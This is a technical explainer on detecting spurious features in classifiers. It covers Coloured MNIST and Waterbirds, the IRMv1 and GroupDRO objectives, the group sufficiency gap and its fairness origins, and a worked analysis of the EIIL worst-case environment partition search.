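# Detecting spurious features with worst-case environment partitions

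## Spurious features, environments and invariance

A spurious feature is a property of the input that predicts the label in the training data but whose relation to the label changes when the data come from a different source. The usual example is a classifier that recognises cows by the green pasture behind them, so it does well on photographs like those it trained on but fails on a cow on a beach. Many researchers also call such features shortcuts, and Creager (2023) uses the two terms as synonyms in *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*. Shortcuts are easy to miss because test data from the same source share the correlation, which keeps accuracy high. One way to expose them is to split the training data into groups so that the same model output goes with very different labels in different groups, then look at what distinguishes the groups.

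### Coloured MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned it into a test case with a known spurious feature, colour. They labelled each image 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, then flipped each label with probability 0.25. They then coloured each image to match its final label (red for 1, green for 0), with some probability of a mismatch. That probability is 20% in one training set, 10% in the other and 90% in the test set, and the three sets are otherwise constructed the same way.

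A rule that reads off the colour and a rule that reads off the digit's shape then have these accuracies:

| Rule | Training set 1 | Training set 2 | Both pooled | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |
| Shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Ordinary training uses only the pooled column, where colour is ten points more accurate than shape. A model can use both features, but its most accurate prediction on the pooled data still follows colour. Colour and shape are independent given the label, so their evidence adds in log-odds, with colour contributing ln(0.85/0.15) ≈ 1.73 and shape ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10. Colour therefore outweighs shape when the two disagree, and shape changes only the model's confidence, which is about 94% when they agree and 65% when they conflict.

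Trained networks behave much as this arithmetic predicts. Arjovsky and colleagues' ordinary network reached 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The training figure can exceed 85% because a network can memorise some of the noisy labels. The same kind of network trained on greyscale copies reached 73.5% on the training sets and 73.0% on the test set, so networks can learn to use shape. The ordinary network relies on colour instead because colour predicts the training labels better.

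### Environments and the invariance constraint

The two training sets are called environments in the literature. An environment is a subset of the data, or a setting where data is collected, in which the relations between features and label are assumed to be fixed. Different hospitals, countries, years or measuring devices can each define an environment. A feature is invariant if it has the same relation to the label in every environment of interest, and spurious otherwise. Both terms therefore depend on the choice of environments. If colour agreed with the label 85% of the time in every environment, there would be no grounds to call it spurious. Other definitions are in use, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still lacks a single formal one.

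Pooling data from different environments discards information about which features are unstable. Suppose 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. Grass is a strong predictor in both countries, but the change from 80% to 90% shows that its association with cows is unstable. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that MNIST lost this kind of information. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and MNIST's creators shuffled them so that the training and test sets would have similar mixes of writers.

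Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, write the requirement on a good model as the environment invariance constraint:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_1] = \mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)=h,\, e_2]$$

Here Φ(x), the model's representation of the input x, may be a long vector or just the final score. The equality has to hold for every value h and every pair of environments. With labels 0 and 1, the expectation is the fraction of positives, so among examples that the model represents in the same way, the share with label 1 should not depend on which environment they came from. Under the common loss functions (squared error and cross-entropy), the best prediction from a representation is this conditional expectation. If the expectations match, the same output rule is therefore optimal in all environments.

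Colour violates the constraint, because the share of red images with label 1 is about 0.8 in the first training environment and 0.9 in the second. Among images of the digits 5 to 9, the share is 0.75 in both training environments and at test time. The average absolute difference between the two sides of the equation is the group sufficiency gap, which is used later to measure reliance. Satisfying the constraint does not guarantee a useful model. A representation that maps every image to the same value satisfies it whenever the overall share of positives is equal across environments, yet predicts nothing. Any training method built on the constraint must therefore also optimise for accuracy.

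The motivation for invariance is causal, since the direct causes of a label tend to keep their relation to it when circumstances change, while the label's relation to its effects can change. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a cause X₁, a label Y and an effect X₂. X₁ is random with variance σ², Y is X₁ plus independent noise of the same variance, and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. A least-squares prediction of Y from X₁ alone has coefficient 1 whatever σ² is. A prediction from both has coefficients 1/(σ²+1) on the cause and σ²/(σ²+1) on the effect, which are 0.09 and 0.91 in an environment with σ² = 10, and 0.05 and 0.95 in one with σ² = 20. A predictor trained on pooled data therefore relies almost entirely on the effect and breaks down in any environment that disturbs X₂. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) concludes from an example of this form that the invariant regressor is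 also the causal one. However, this equivalence concerns invariance across all the environments that interventions could produce, and two training environments are a much weaker test. The causal order is known by construction in Coloured MNIST, where the digit produces the label and the label produces the colour, but it is debatable for natural images.

### Three training objectives

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is ordinary training. It minimises the average loss ℓ over all the data and ignores environments:

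$$\min_{\Phi}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\Phi(x), y)]$$

Minimising this expression favours any feature that lowers the average loss, whether or not its correlation with the label is stable. This is why the model uses colour.

Invariant risk minimisation, the proposal of Arjovsky and colleagues, looks for a representation on which a single classifier is optimal in every environment at once. Stated exactly, that is an optimisation problem with further optimisation problems inside it, so they put forward a practical form, IRMv1:

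$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e} \Big( R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \,\big\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1}\, R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \big\|^2 \Big)$$

Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, Φ now stands for the whole predictor, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The number w multiplies the model's output and stays fixed at 1. The gradient measures whether environment e would be better served by stretching or shrinking the output a little. If it would, the output is miscalibrated there, and the penalty is positive. (Creager and colleagues print the penalty without the square; it vanishes in the same places.)

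A classifier that uses only colour and is always 85% confident is well calibrated on the pooled data. In the 80% environment it is overconfident, so a smaller w would reduce the loss. In the 90% environment it is underconfident, so a larger w would. With cross-entropy loss, the derivatives with respect to w are about +0.09 and −0.09, and the only rescaling that makes both zero is setting the output to zero. A shape classifier with 75% confidence has a derivative of zero in each environment. With a large enough λ, the shape classifier therefore has the lower penalised loss, even though the colour classifier has the lower average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues' IRMv1 network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% at test, against a ceiling of 75% for any invariant model. IRMv1 also has well-documented failures as a training method, which are relevant to retraining.

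GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, takes a different route and minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(\Phi(x), y) \mid g]$$

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, define the groups by combining the label with the spurious feature. The maximum loss over groups also bounds the loss on every mixture of them, because no mixture can have a higher loss than its worst member. The objective compares losses and has no invariance condition, whereas IRMv1 compares the relation between output and label. Its usefulness therefore depends entirely on whether the shortcut gets some group wrong.

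### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues built the Waterbirds dataset to study such groups in realistic images. They cut birds out of one photograph collection, sorted the species into waterbirds and landbirds, and pasted the birds onto backgrounds from another collection: ocean or lake for water, bamboo or broadleaf forest for land. In the training set 95% of the birds of each kind appear on the matching background. The four groups are very unequal, as the counts in *ExMap* (2024) show:

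| Training images | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that uses only the background classifies 4,555 of these 4,795 images correctly. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, makes up 1.2% of the total, so a model could misclassify all of them and lose little more than one percentage point of average accuracy. Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. To measure it reliably, Sagawa and colleagues split each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds in the test set, which contains 642 waterbirds on land. Their ERM network had an average test accuracy of 97.3% (with the groups weighted by their training shares) and a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

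GroupDRO does not fix this automatically. A large network can fit every training image, which brings the loss of every group close to zero and leaves the worst-case objective with almost no loss left to reduce. Sagawa and colleagues found that the method needs strong regularisation, a constraint that stops the network from fitting the training data perfectly. With a heavy penalty on the size of the weights, GroupDRO reached 84.6% accuracy on the worst test group, while ERM fell to 21.3% under the same penalty.

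Those results date from 2019, but newer models have the same weakness. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, report that the image encoders of CLIP and SigLIP 2, two widely used models trained on paired images and text, still associate objects with their backgrounds. Their own method, which trains on synthetic scenes, exceeded 90% worst-group accuracy on a version of Waterbirds with no mismatched birds in the training data. Increasing model size alone does not solve the problem. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (2026) reports controlled comparisons in which larger models gained 2.6% on average on the general benchmark ImageNet but lost 4.2% in worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars, a dataset where both the background and a nearby object act as shortcuts for the type of car.

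### When nobody has labelled the environments

IRMv1 needs to know which environment each training example belongs to, and GroupDRO needs to know its group, but most datasets record neither. Creager and colleagues mention privacy rules and the difficulty of obtaining the labels. They add that even when a medical dataset lists the scanner, department and hospital for every image, it may be unclear which of these to treat as the environment. Human annotators cost money and find only what they think to look for. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, observe that people may be unable to see the patterns that mislead a network, and that different patterns mislead different models. According to *SPELUNKA* (2026), finding spurious correlations in models that combine images and text remains an open challenge because nobody knows in advance which biases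 a model encodes.

Supplied environments can also be poor. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies invariant risk minimisation to text classifiers, states that the spurious correlation has to vary across the training environments while the real relation stays the same. The supplied environments in Coloured MNIST barely meet this condition. Creager and colleagues calculate that they give a colour classifier a group sufficiency gap of 0.1. Splitting the images by whether their colour matches the label would give a gap of 1, the maximum.

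Weak contrast between environments can lower accuracy in practice. On Coloured MNIST, Pezeshki and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 10.1% from GroupDRO with the supplied environments and 69.7% with environments they inferred from the data. The supplied environments gave a poor result because colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in both, and shape only 75%, so even a model trained for its worst environment does best by following colour. Weak contrast also makes the invariant structure harder to estimate. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the difference between environments by a separation parameter γ and show, under certain regularity assumptions, that the estimation error grows as 1/γ², so halving the separation quadruples the error.

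Splitting the data at random does not help, since two random halves follow the same distribution. Splitting on an arbitrary variable can produce a strong contrast, but Arjovsky and colleagues warn that it may also create new spurious correlations and destroy the invariance one wanted to keep. Creager and colleagues instead use a trained model's own bias to guide the split. With an inspection added before the retraining, the procedure has three steps:

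1. Fix a reference model, usually one trained by ERM, which one hopes relies on the spurious feature.
2. Search for the partition of the training examples that this model handles least consistently, meaning the one on which it most violates the environment invariance constraint.
3. Inspect the partition to see which feature separates its parts, then treat the parts as environments and retrain with an objective such as IRMv1 or GroupDRO.

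## Measuring reliance with the group sufficiency gap

A model either satisfies the environment invariance constraint or violates it, so comparing partitions requires a measure of how badly the constraint fails. Creager and colleagues use the group sufficiency gap. For a model that gives each input x a score S(x), and two environments e₁ and e₂, it is

$$\Delta(S,e)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\Big|\,\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_1]-\mathbb{E}[y\mid S(x),e_2]\,\Big|$$

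Among examples with the same score, the share of positives may differ between e₁ and e₂. The group sufficiency gap is the average size of this difference over all scores, weighted by the number of examples with each score. With labels 0 and 1, the gap lies between 0 and 1. It is the same whether the score is a probability or a log-odds value, because the score is only used to group the examples.

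A calibration curve plots the share of positives against the score, and the gap is the average vertical distance between the two environments' curves. A model is calibrated if its curve follows the diagonal, so that 80% of the examples with score 0.8 are positive. A model calibrated in both environments has a gap of zero, since both curves lie on the diagonal. A badly calibrated model can also have a gap of zero. For example, if a shape classifier is always 90% confident and right 75% of the time in each environment, its curves miss the diagonal by the same amount. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) treats calibration in several domains as a special case of invariance and proves that, under certain conditions, a model calibrated in all of them is free of spurious correlations.

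Arjovsky and colleagues plotted these curves for their Coloured MNIST networks. The IRMv1 network's curves were closer together than the ERM network's but still separated at extreme scores. They suspect the curves separate there because few examples have such scores, which makes small differences hard to estimate.

The definition needs the absolute value because, without it, positive differences at some scores cancel negative ones at others. If the scores have the same distribution in both environments, the gap then reduces to E[y | e₁] − E[y | e₂], the difference in the overall share of positive labels, which does not depend on the model. The formula printed in an appendix by Creager and colleagues omits the absolute value, although the proof that follows uses it. The version in Creager's thesis omits it too.

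### The gaps on Coloured MNIST

The Coloured MNIST training data consist of 50,000 images, 25,000 in each supplied environment. Colour matches the label in 80% of the first set and 90% of the second, which makes 20,000 + 22,500 = 42,500 matching images and 7,500 mismatched ones. A classifier that uses only colour has two scores, one for red and one for green. If the two labels are equally common, which is very nearly true, the counts are:

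| Partition | Environment | Red images with label 1 | Green images with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | First (25,000) | 10,000 of 12,500 = 0.8 | 2,500 of 12,500 = 0.2 |
| Supplied | Second (25,000) | 11,250 of 12,500 = 0.9 | 1,250 of 12,500 = 0.1 |
| Colour agreement | Match (42,500) | 21,250 of 21,250 = 1 | 0 of 21,250 = 0 |
| Colour agreement | Mismatch (7,500) | 0 of 3,750 = 0 | 3,750 of 3,750 = 1 |

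Half of the images are red, so the supplied environments give a gap of ½|0.8 − 0.9| + ½|0.2 − 0.1| = 0.1. Splitting by whether colour agrees with the label gives ½|1 − 0| + ½|0 − 1| = 1, the maximum. Without the absolute values, both sums would be zero. (The last line of Creager and colleagues' own calculation of the 0.1 has a minus sign between the two terms where there should be a plus.)

A classifier that uses only shape also has two scores, one for the digits 5 to 9 and one for 0 to 4. Its counts, rounded to whole images, are:

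| Partition | Environment | Digits 5–9 with label 1 | Digits 0–4 with label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied | First | 9,375 of 12,500 = 0.75 | 3,125 of 12,500 = 0.25 |
| Supplied | Second | 9,375 of 12,500 = 0.75 | 3,125 of 12,500 = 0.25 |
| Colour agreement | Match | 15,938 of 21,250 = 0.75 | 5,313 of 21,250 = 0.25 |
| Colour agreement | Mismatch | 2,813 of 3,750 = 0.75 | 938 of 3,750 = 0.25 |

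The shares agree in each column, so the gap is 0 under both partitions. The zeros under colour agreement are easiest to understand in the simplified problem of *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), which replaces each image with two bits, one for shape and one for colour. Each bit equals the label except when a random flip intervenes, and the two flips are independent. Sorting the images by whether the colour flip occurred therefore reveals nothing about the shape flip, and the relation between shape and label is the same in both groups. (By the same reasoning, a split by whether shape agrees with the label would give the shape classifier a gap of 1 and the colour classifier a gap of 0.)

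### Proposition 1

Creager and colleagues' Proposition 1 generalises the colour result to any binary label y and binary spurious feature z. It has two directions:

- If the environments separate the examples with y = z from those with y ≠ z, a classifier that predicts from z alone has the largest possible gap.
- If the classifier predicts from z alone, splitting the examples by whether y = z produces the largest possible gap.

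The proof assumes that both values of z occur in both environments, so that all the conditional expectations exist. Each expectation is a share between 0 and 1, so the two differ by at most 1 at any score, and no gap can exceed 1. It remains to show that the pairing of S(x) = z with the agreement split reaches this bound. When z = 1, every matching example has y = 1 and every mismatched example has y = 0, a difference of |1 − 0| = 1. When z = 0, every matching example has y = 0 and every mismatched example has y = 1, which is again a difference of 1. The average is therefore 1. No other classifier can do better on this partition, which proves the first direction, and no other partition can do better for this classifier, which proves the second. (In the main text, the first direction covers any two environments where z agrees with the label at different rates, but the published proof deals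 only with the exact split.)

Neither maximum is unique. Under the agreement split, any score that determines z reaches a gap of 1. To see that no other score does, take a score value h at which the difference is 1, and suppose the matching examples there are all positive and the mismatched ones all negative. The matching examples then have z = y = 1, and the mismatched ones have y = 0 and hence z = 1, so every example with score h has z = 1. If the labels are reversed, the same argument gives z = 0 for every example with score h.

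For example, the most accurate model of the pooled Coloured MNIST data has a separate score for each combination of colour and shape. Each score belongs to a single colour, so under the agreement split this model has a gap of 1, the same as the colour-only classifier. Under the supplied environments, the two models' gaps differ only slightly. Where colour and shape predict the same label (67.5% of the images), the share of images whose label matches the colour is 0.923 in the first environment and 0.964 in the second. Where they conflict, it is 0.571 and 0.750. The weighted average difference is 0.086, against 0.1 for colour alone. A gap of 1 under the agreement split therefore shows that the scores separate red images from green ones, but not that the model ignores shape.

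With the colour-only classifier fixed, one other partition, the split by label alone, also reaches a gap of 1, which complicates the search for a worst case.

### Origins in fairness research

The gap comes from research on whether risk scores treat groups of people fairly. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that a score for predicting reoffending had different false positive rates for black and white defendants. The company behind the score replied that the score was calibrated for each race. These are different criteria, and later work showed that a score can rarely satisfy both.

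The company's defence is close to a criterion called sufficiency, under which group membership adds nothing to the prediction once the score is known. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, measure departures from it with a sufficiency gap:

$$\mathrm{suf}_f(A)=\mathbb{E}\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X)]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid f(X),A]\,\big|$$

Here f is the score and A the group. This formula, from Liu and colleagues, compares each group's curve with the pooled curve, whereas Creager and colleagues compare the two groups directly. If a fraction π of the examples at some score belongs to the first group, the pooled share of positives lies closer to that of the larger group, and Liu and colleagues' measure equals 2π(1−π) times the direct difference. For the colour-only classifier, the supplied environments have π = 0.5, so a direct difference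 of 0.1 becomes 0.05. The agreement split has π = 0.85, so a difference of 1 becomes 0.255. Liu and colleagues' older measure therefore gives less weight to small groups, while the newer one weights a group of 7,500 the same as one of 42,500.

Liu and colleagues' main result is that ordinary training tends to make the sufficiency gap small:

$$\mathrm{suf}_f(A)\le 4\sqrt{\frac{L(f)-L^*}{\kappa}}$$

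L(f) is the model's expected loss, L\* is the loss of the best predictor that sees both the features and the group, and κ is a constant that depends on the loss function (1 for squared error). They tested this with logistic regression on the Adult dataset of 48,842 people, predicting whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups' calibration curves had overlapping confidence intervals at every score decile, both by gender and by race, even when the model did not have the group variable.

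This result is consistent with Coloured MNIST, where an ordinary classifier can have a gap of 1. The groups there depend on whether an image's colour agrees with its label, which nobody can tell from the image alone. A predictor given that information as well as the image could determine the label exactly, so L\* is 0. With squared error, the colour classifier's loss is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275 and the bound is 1.43, which is too large to rule out any gap. The theorem therefore gives a useful bound for groups that the features largely reveal, but not for groups that depend on the label.

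These results seem to apply to neural networks, although Creager and colleagues write that the assumption of convex losses rules this out. The theorem requires the loss to be convex in the prediction, as squared error and cross-entropy are, and it applies to a score from any source. It is uncertain, however, whether a network's excess loss is small.

### Searching for badly served groups

Liu and colleagues start from groups already recorded. Two other lines of fairness research look for unnamed groups, and Creager and colleagues say this kind of work inspired their search.

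*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires a predictor to be approximately calibrated on every sufficiently large group in a rich collection. The collection might contain every group defined by a conjunction of four attributes, or by a small decision tree. The paper's algorithm repeatedly searches for a group and a score at which the predictions are wrong on average, then corrects them. In the worst case, this search is as hard as a learning problem known to be very difficult.

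Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, make the search practical by relaxing the requirement. Predictions must be nearly unbiased on average within each group, but not at each score. To find a group that fails, they train a simple auditor, such as a ridge regression or a decision tree, to predict the model's error f(x) − y from the input. If the auditor's output correlates with the error, it has found people for whom the model performs badly. One of their applications was recognizing gender in photographs, where earlier research had found accuracy differences of up to 34% between darker-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

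Both methods define groups from the input alone, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues explain why. If an auditor waits for the outcomes and then picks a group that did better than predicted, the predictor may have overlooked real potential, or the group may have been lucky. They conclude that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy on a group that can be identified only after the outcomes are known. Environment inference drops this safeguard, because its partitions can depend on the label as well as the input. Multicalibration excludes groups like those in the colour-agreement split, and the colour-only classifier, with scores of 0.85 and 0.15, is perfectly calibrated by colour on the pooled data. A large gap on such a split therefore does not prove that there is an avoidable error on the training distribution. The gap becomes a problem if the mix of matching and mismatched images changes, as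 it does in the test set.

### Accuracy, loss and error rates

The gap does not measure accuracy. On the supplied environments, the colour classifier is more accurate than the shape classifier but has a larger gap. A perfect classifier has a gap of 0, and so does a constant one if the environments have the same share of positives.

If the environments have different shares of positives, even a constant classifier has a gap. For example, a classifier that always outputs 0.5 has a gap of 0.4 between environments with 70% and 30% positives, although it uses no features. Its cross-entropy loss is ln 2 on every example, so the environments have identical losses. Conversely, if a model is calibrated in both environments but mostly gives scores near 0.5 in one and near 0.95 in the other, its losses differ greatly while the gap is zero. The partition with the largest gap can therefore differ from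 the one that is worst under GroupDRO, which compares losses.

A group sufficiency gap of zero does not guarantee equal error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe a forecaster who predicts rain with probability 0.8 every day in one city and 0.2 every day in another, and it rains at those rates. On dry days, the first city still has a much higher forecast than the second. The gap is undefined here because the two cities never receive the same forecast, but it is defined if each city receives both. Suppose the first city gets the 0.8 forecast on 80 days out of 100 and the 0.2 forecast on the other 20, the second city gets the reverse, and both forecasts are calibrated in both cities. The gap is then zero. If a forecast of 0.8 counts as predicting rain, the first city has false alarms on 16 of its 32 dry days (50%) and the second on 4 of its 68 (6%).

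Liu and colleagues prove that when the share of positives differs between groups and the labels are not perfectly predictable, a score close enough to the best possible one must differ on average between people in different groups who have the same outcome. In their data on 7,214 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, training on more examples reduced the sufficiency gap by race, but the corresponding measure for equal error rates settled at about 0.05.

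### Estimating the gap from data

A neural network's score is continuous, so hardly any two examples share one exactly. The usual solution is to group the scores into bins and compare the environments within each bin:

$$\hat\Delta=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\,\bar y_{b,1}-\bar y_{b,2}\,\big|$$

Here n_b is the number of examples in bin b, n is the total, and the two averages are the shares of positives in each environment. A bin with examples from only one environment allows no comparison. Dropping it is reasonable if one reports how much data was dropped.

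Wide bins can distort the estimate in either direction. Suppose a model is calibrated in both environments, but within the bin from 0.3 to 0.4 one environment's scores cluster at 0.31 and the other's at 0.39. The shares of positives then differ by 0.08 even though the true gap is zero. If the environments' calibration curves cross inside a bin, averaging hides the difference. Liu and colleagues used ten equal-width bins and noted that the estimate depends on the number of bins. In the smaller Broward dataset, some bins had too few people, so they switched to eight bins based on quantiles. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) supports this choice for a closely related quantity, the distance between a single calibration curve and the diagonal. Bins with equal numbers of examples consistently gave better estimates than equal-width bins, and the best number of bins depended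 on the sample size. Very confident models may also fill too few bins. Creager found that the reference model for Coloured MNIST filled only two, so the estimate only compares the examples predicted as 0 and those predicted as 1.

The formula above uses averages, which are necessary when environments differ in size. The binned expression in the main text of Creager and colleagues' paper subtracts sums of labels instead. Taken literally, it would indicate a violation for the shape classifier under the agreement split only because one environment has 42,500 images and the other 7,500. Their appendix divides by each environment's size.

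Sampling noise is harder to remove, because it biases the estimate upwards. When the true difference in a bin is zero, the observed difference falls on either side of zero, and taking the absolute value turns every deviation into a positive contribution. For a true share p and n₁ and n₂ examples from the two environments, the expected contribution is approximately

$$0.8\,\sqrt{p(1-p)\Big(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\Big)}$$

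With 50 examples from each environment and p = 0.5, this is 0.08. A model with no gap, measured on 1,000 examples in ten such bins, would therefore have an estimated gap almost as large as the colour classifier's on the supplied environments. The problem is negligible on the full Coloured MNIST data, where the shape classifier's estimated gap should be around 0.004 for the supplied environments and 0.006 for the agreement split.

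The smaller environment contributes most of the expected noise in the formula. In Waterbirds, only 240 training images show a bird on the wrong background, which leaves 24 in each of ten bins. Where half the birds in a bin are waterbirds, the expected noise is again about 0.08, however many matching images there are. Some of the gap may also be real, even for a good model. Liu and colleagues prove that in the worst case a score learned from n examples still has a true gap of order 1/√(pn), where p is now the share of the smallest group.

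Randomly shuffling the environment assignments within each score bin gives a baseline for the gap. Each shuffle keeps the number of examples from each environment in each bin but breaks any link between environment and label, so recomputing the gap over many shuffles shows how large a gap noise alone produces. The comparison is fair only if the partition was chosen without using these labels. A search that uses the labels can fit their noise, so its baseline has to come from running the same search on shuffled labels. An unrestricted search would still reach a gap of 1 on shuffled labels by splitting on the label.

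Held-out data guard against this kind of overfitting and against memorisation by the model. If a network fits every training label perfectly, it gives positives and negatives different scores, so each score occurs with only one label in both environments. The gap on the training set is then zero for any partition, however much the network relies on the background. Kim and colleagues' auditing algorithm draws a fresh sample for every round, and they warn that an expressive enough auditor will eventually fit noise.

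Testing an inferred partition on held-out data takes an extra step. Creager and colleagues store a separate probability for each training example, so these probabilities don't assign new images to environments. Someone first has to inspect the partition and work out a rule that applies to any labelled image, such as "the colour matches the label".

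## Finding the worst-case partition for a fixed model

EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning), a method by Creager and colleagues, fixes the model and searches for environments that make the IRMv1 penalty large. The 50,000 training images of Coloured MNIST can be split into two environments in more than 10^15,000 ways, too many to compare one by one. EIIL therefore gives each example a probability of belonging to each environment instead of assigning it to one, which makes the problem smooth enough for gradient methods.

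### The search step by step

The search first freezes the reference model and runs it once over the training set. For each example i, the model outputs a logit sᵢ, its predicted log-odds that the label is 1. The rest of the search uses only these logits and the labels.

Each example then gets a probability qᵢ of belonging to environment 1, and 1 − qᵢ of belonging to environment 2. These probabilities start at random values. They define a soft loss for each environment, in which an example counts in proportion to its probability of being there:

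$$\tilde R^e(\Phi,q)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i)$$

N is the size of the whole training set, not of the environment. The search takes the derivative of each soft loss with respect to w, the fixed output multiplier from IRMv1, and adjusts the probabilities to make these derivatives as large as possible:

$$\max_q\ \sum_e \big\|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\tilde R^e(w\cdot\Phi,q)\big\|^2$$

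The average loss, which is the other half of the IRMv1 objective, drops out because only the violation of the invariance constraint matters here.

With cross-entropy, example i contributes a derivative of

$$c_i=(\hat y_i-y_i)\,s_i$$

where ŷᵢ is the predicted probability of label 1. This number depends only on the logit and the label, so it never changes during the search. The pseudocode below follows the published algorithm but writes the derivative out, where the original leaves it to automatic differentiation:

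```
input: reference model f, examples (x_i, y_i) for i = 1..N, number of steps T

for each i:
    s_i = f(x_i)                        # one pass through the frozen network
    c_i = (sigmoid(s_i) - y_i) * s_i
    a_i = random number                 # q_i = sigmoid(a_i) lies between 0 and 1

repeat T times:
    q_i = sigmoid(a_i) for each i
    g1 = (1/N) * sum of q_i * c_i
    g2 = (1/N) * sum of (1 - q_i) * c_i
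    update every a_i to increase g1^2 + g2^2

for each i:
    put example i in environment 1 with probability q_i, otherwise in 2
```

The random draw in the last step has little effect if the probabilities have reached 0 or 1, but it can put many examples in the wrong environment if the search stops early. Suppose the search on Coloured MNIST is moving towards a split by colour agreement, but every probability has only reached 0.9 or 0.1. The draw then puts about 4,250 of the 42,500 matching images in the environment meant for mismatches, along with about 6,750 mismatched images. For a colour-only classifier, this reduces the group sufficiency gap from 1 to 0.59. Assigning each example to its more probable environment avoids this.

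### Settings and cost

Creager and colleagues optimise the probabilities with Adam, which scales each parameter's steps by the recent size of its gradients. The scaling is useful here because the factor 1/N makes every individual gradient tiny. Each step uses the full training set. Their settings and running times, on one NVIDIA Tesla P100 processor, were:

| | Coloured MNIST | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
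| Training examples | 50,000 | 4,795 |
| Training of the reference model | 1,000 steps | 1 pass over the data |
| Search steps | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Adam learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Final training method | IRMv1 | GroupDRO |
| Time for the final method alone | 2.20 minutes | 4.716 hours |
| Time for the whole procedure | 6.6 minutes | 4.737 hours |

The Coloured MNIST times cover ten runs. Ordinary training took 2.18 minutes, so by subtraction the ten searches took about 2.2 minutes, or 13 seconds each. On Waterbirds, the reference model and the search together added about 76 seconds, or 0.4%. The search has one parameter per training example, or 50,000 on Coloured MNIST, where the network has about 306,000 weights. Apart from the single pass that produces the logits, the compute needed for the search grows with the size of the dataset but not the network. Creager has published the code,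 including a script that runs the search and then IRMv1 on Coloured MNIST.

### The penalty worked by hand

Take the calibrated colour-only classifier, whose probabilities of 0.85 for red images and 0.15 for green correspond to logits of +1.735 and −1.735. Only two values of the derivative are then possible:

- If the colour matches the label, the derivative is −0.15 × 1.735 = −0.26. Stretching the logits would lower the loss on this image.
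- If the colour does not match, the derivative is 0.85 × 1.735 = +1.47. Shrinking the logits would lower the loss.

The mismatched images have much larger derivatives but are much rarer, and over the pooled data the two kinds cancel exactly. In an environment where a share m of the images match, the mean derivative is 1.735 × (0.85 − m). This gives the following values, with each derivative averaged over its own environment:

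| Partition | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Sum of squares | Group sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two random halves | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Supplied environments | +0.087 | −0.087 | 0.015 | 0.1 |
| Colour agrees with label or not | −0.26 | +1.47 | 2.24 | 1 |
| Shape agrees with label or not | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Label 1 or label 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The penalty for the colour-agreement split is about 150 times that for the supplied environments. Splitting by shape agreement gives zero penalty, since colour matches the label 85% of the time whether or not shape does. The last row is a problem for the theory, because splitting by label produces the largest possible gap but no penalty.

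The algorithm itself divides by N, which multiplies each mean by its environment's share of the data. The colour-agreement split then has derivatives of −0.22 and +0.22, whose squares sum to 0.098, compared with 0.004 for the supplied environments. The partitions keep the same order here, but the choice of divisor matters for other models.

### The optimum is a split by the model's errors

Nothing so far guarantees that the search finds the colour-agreement split. A short derivation, which is not in Creager and colleagues' paper, shows where it ends up. The two soft derivatives g₁ and g₂ always add up to the same total G, the derivative on the pooled data. Hence

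$$g_1^2+g_2^2=\tfrac12 G^2+\tfrac12(g_1-g_2)^2,\qquad g_1-g_2=\frac1N\sum_i(2q_i-1)\,c_i$$

The probabilities affect only the difference between the environments. This difference is a sum with one term per example, so it is largest when every example with a positive cᵢ has probability 1 and every example with a negative cᵢ has probability 0, or the other way round.

The value cᵢ is negative if the model's prediction, thresholded at 0.5, is correct, and positive if it is wrong. The best partition therefore puts the examples that the reference model classifies correctly in one environment and its mistakes in the other. This holds for any binary classifier with a single logit that gets at least one example right and at least one wrong. For the colour-only classifier, the mistakes are exactly the images whose colour does not match the label.

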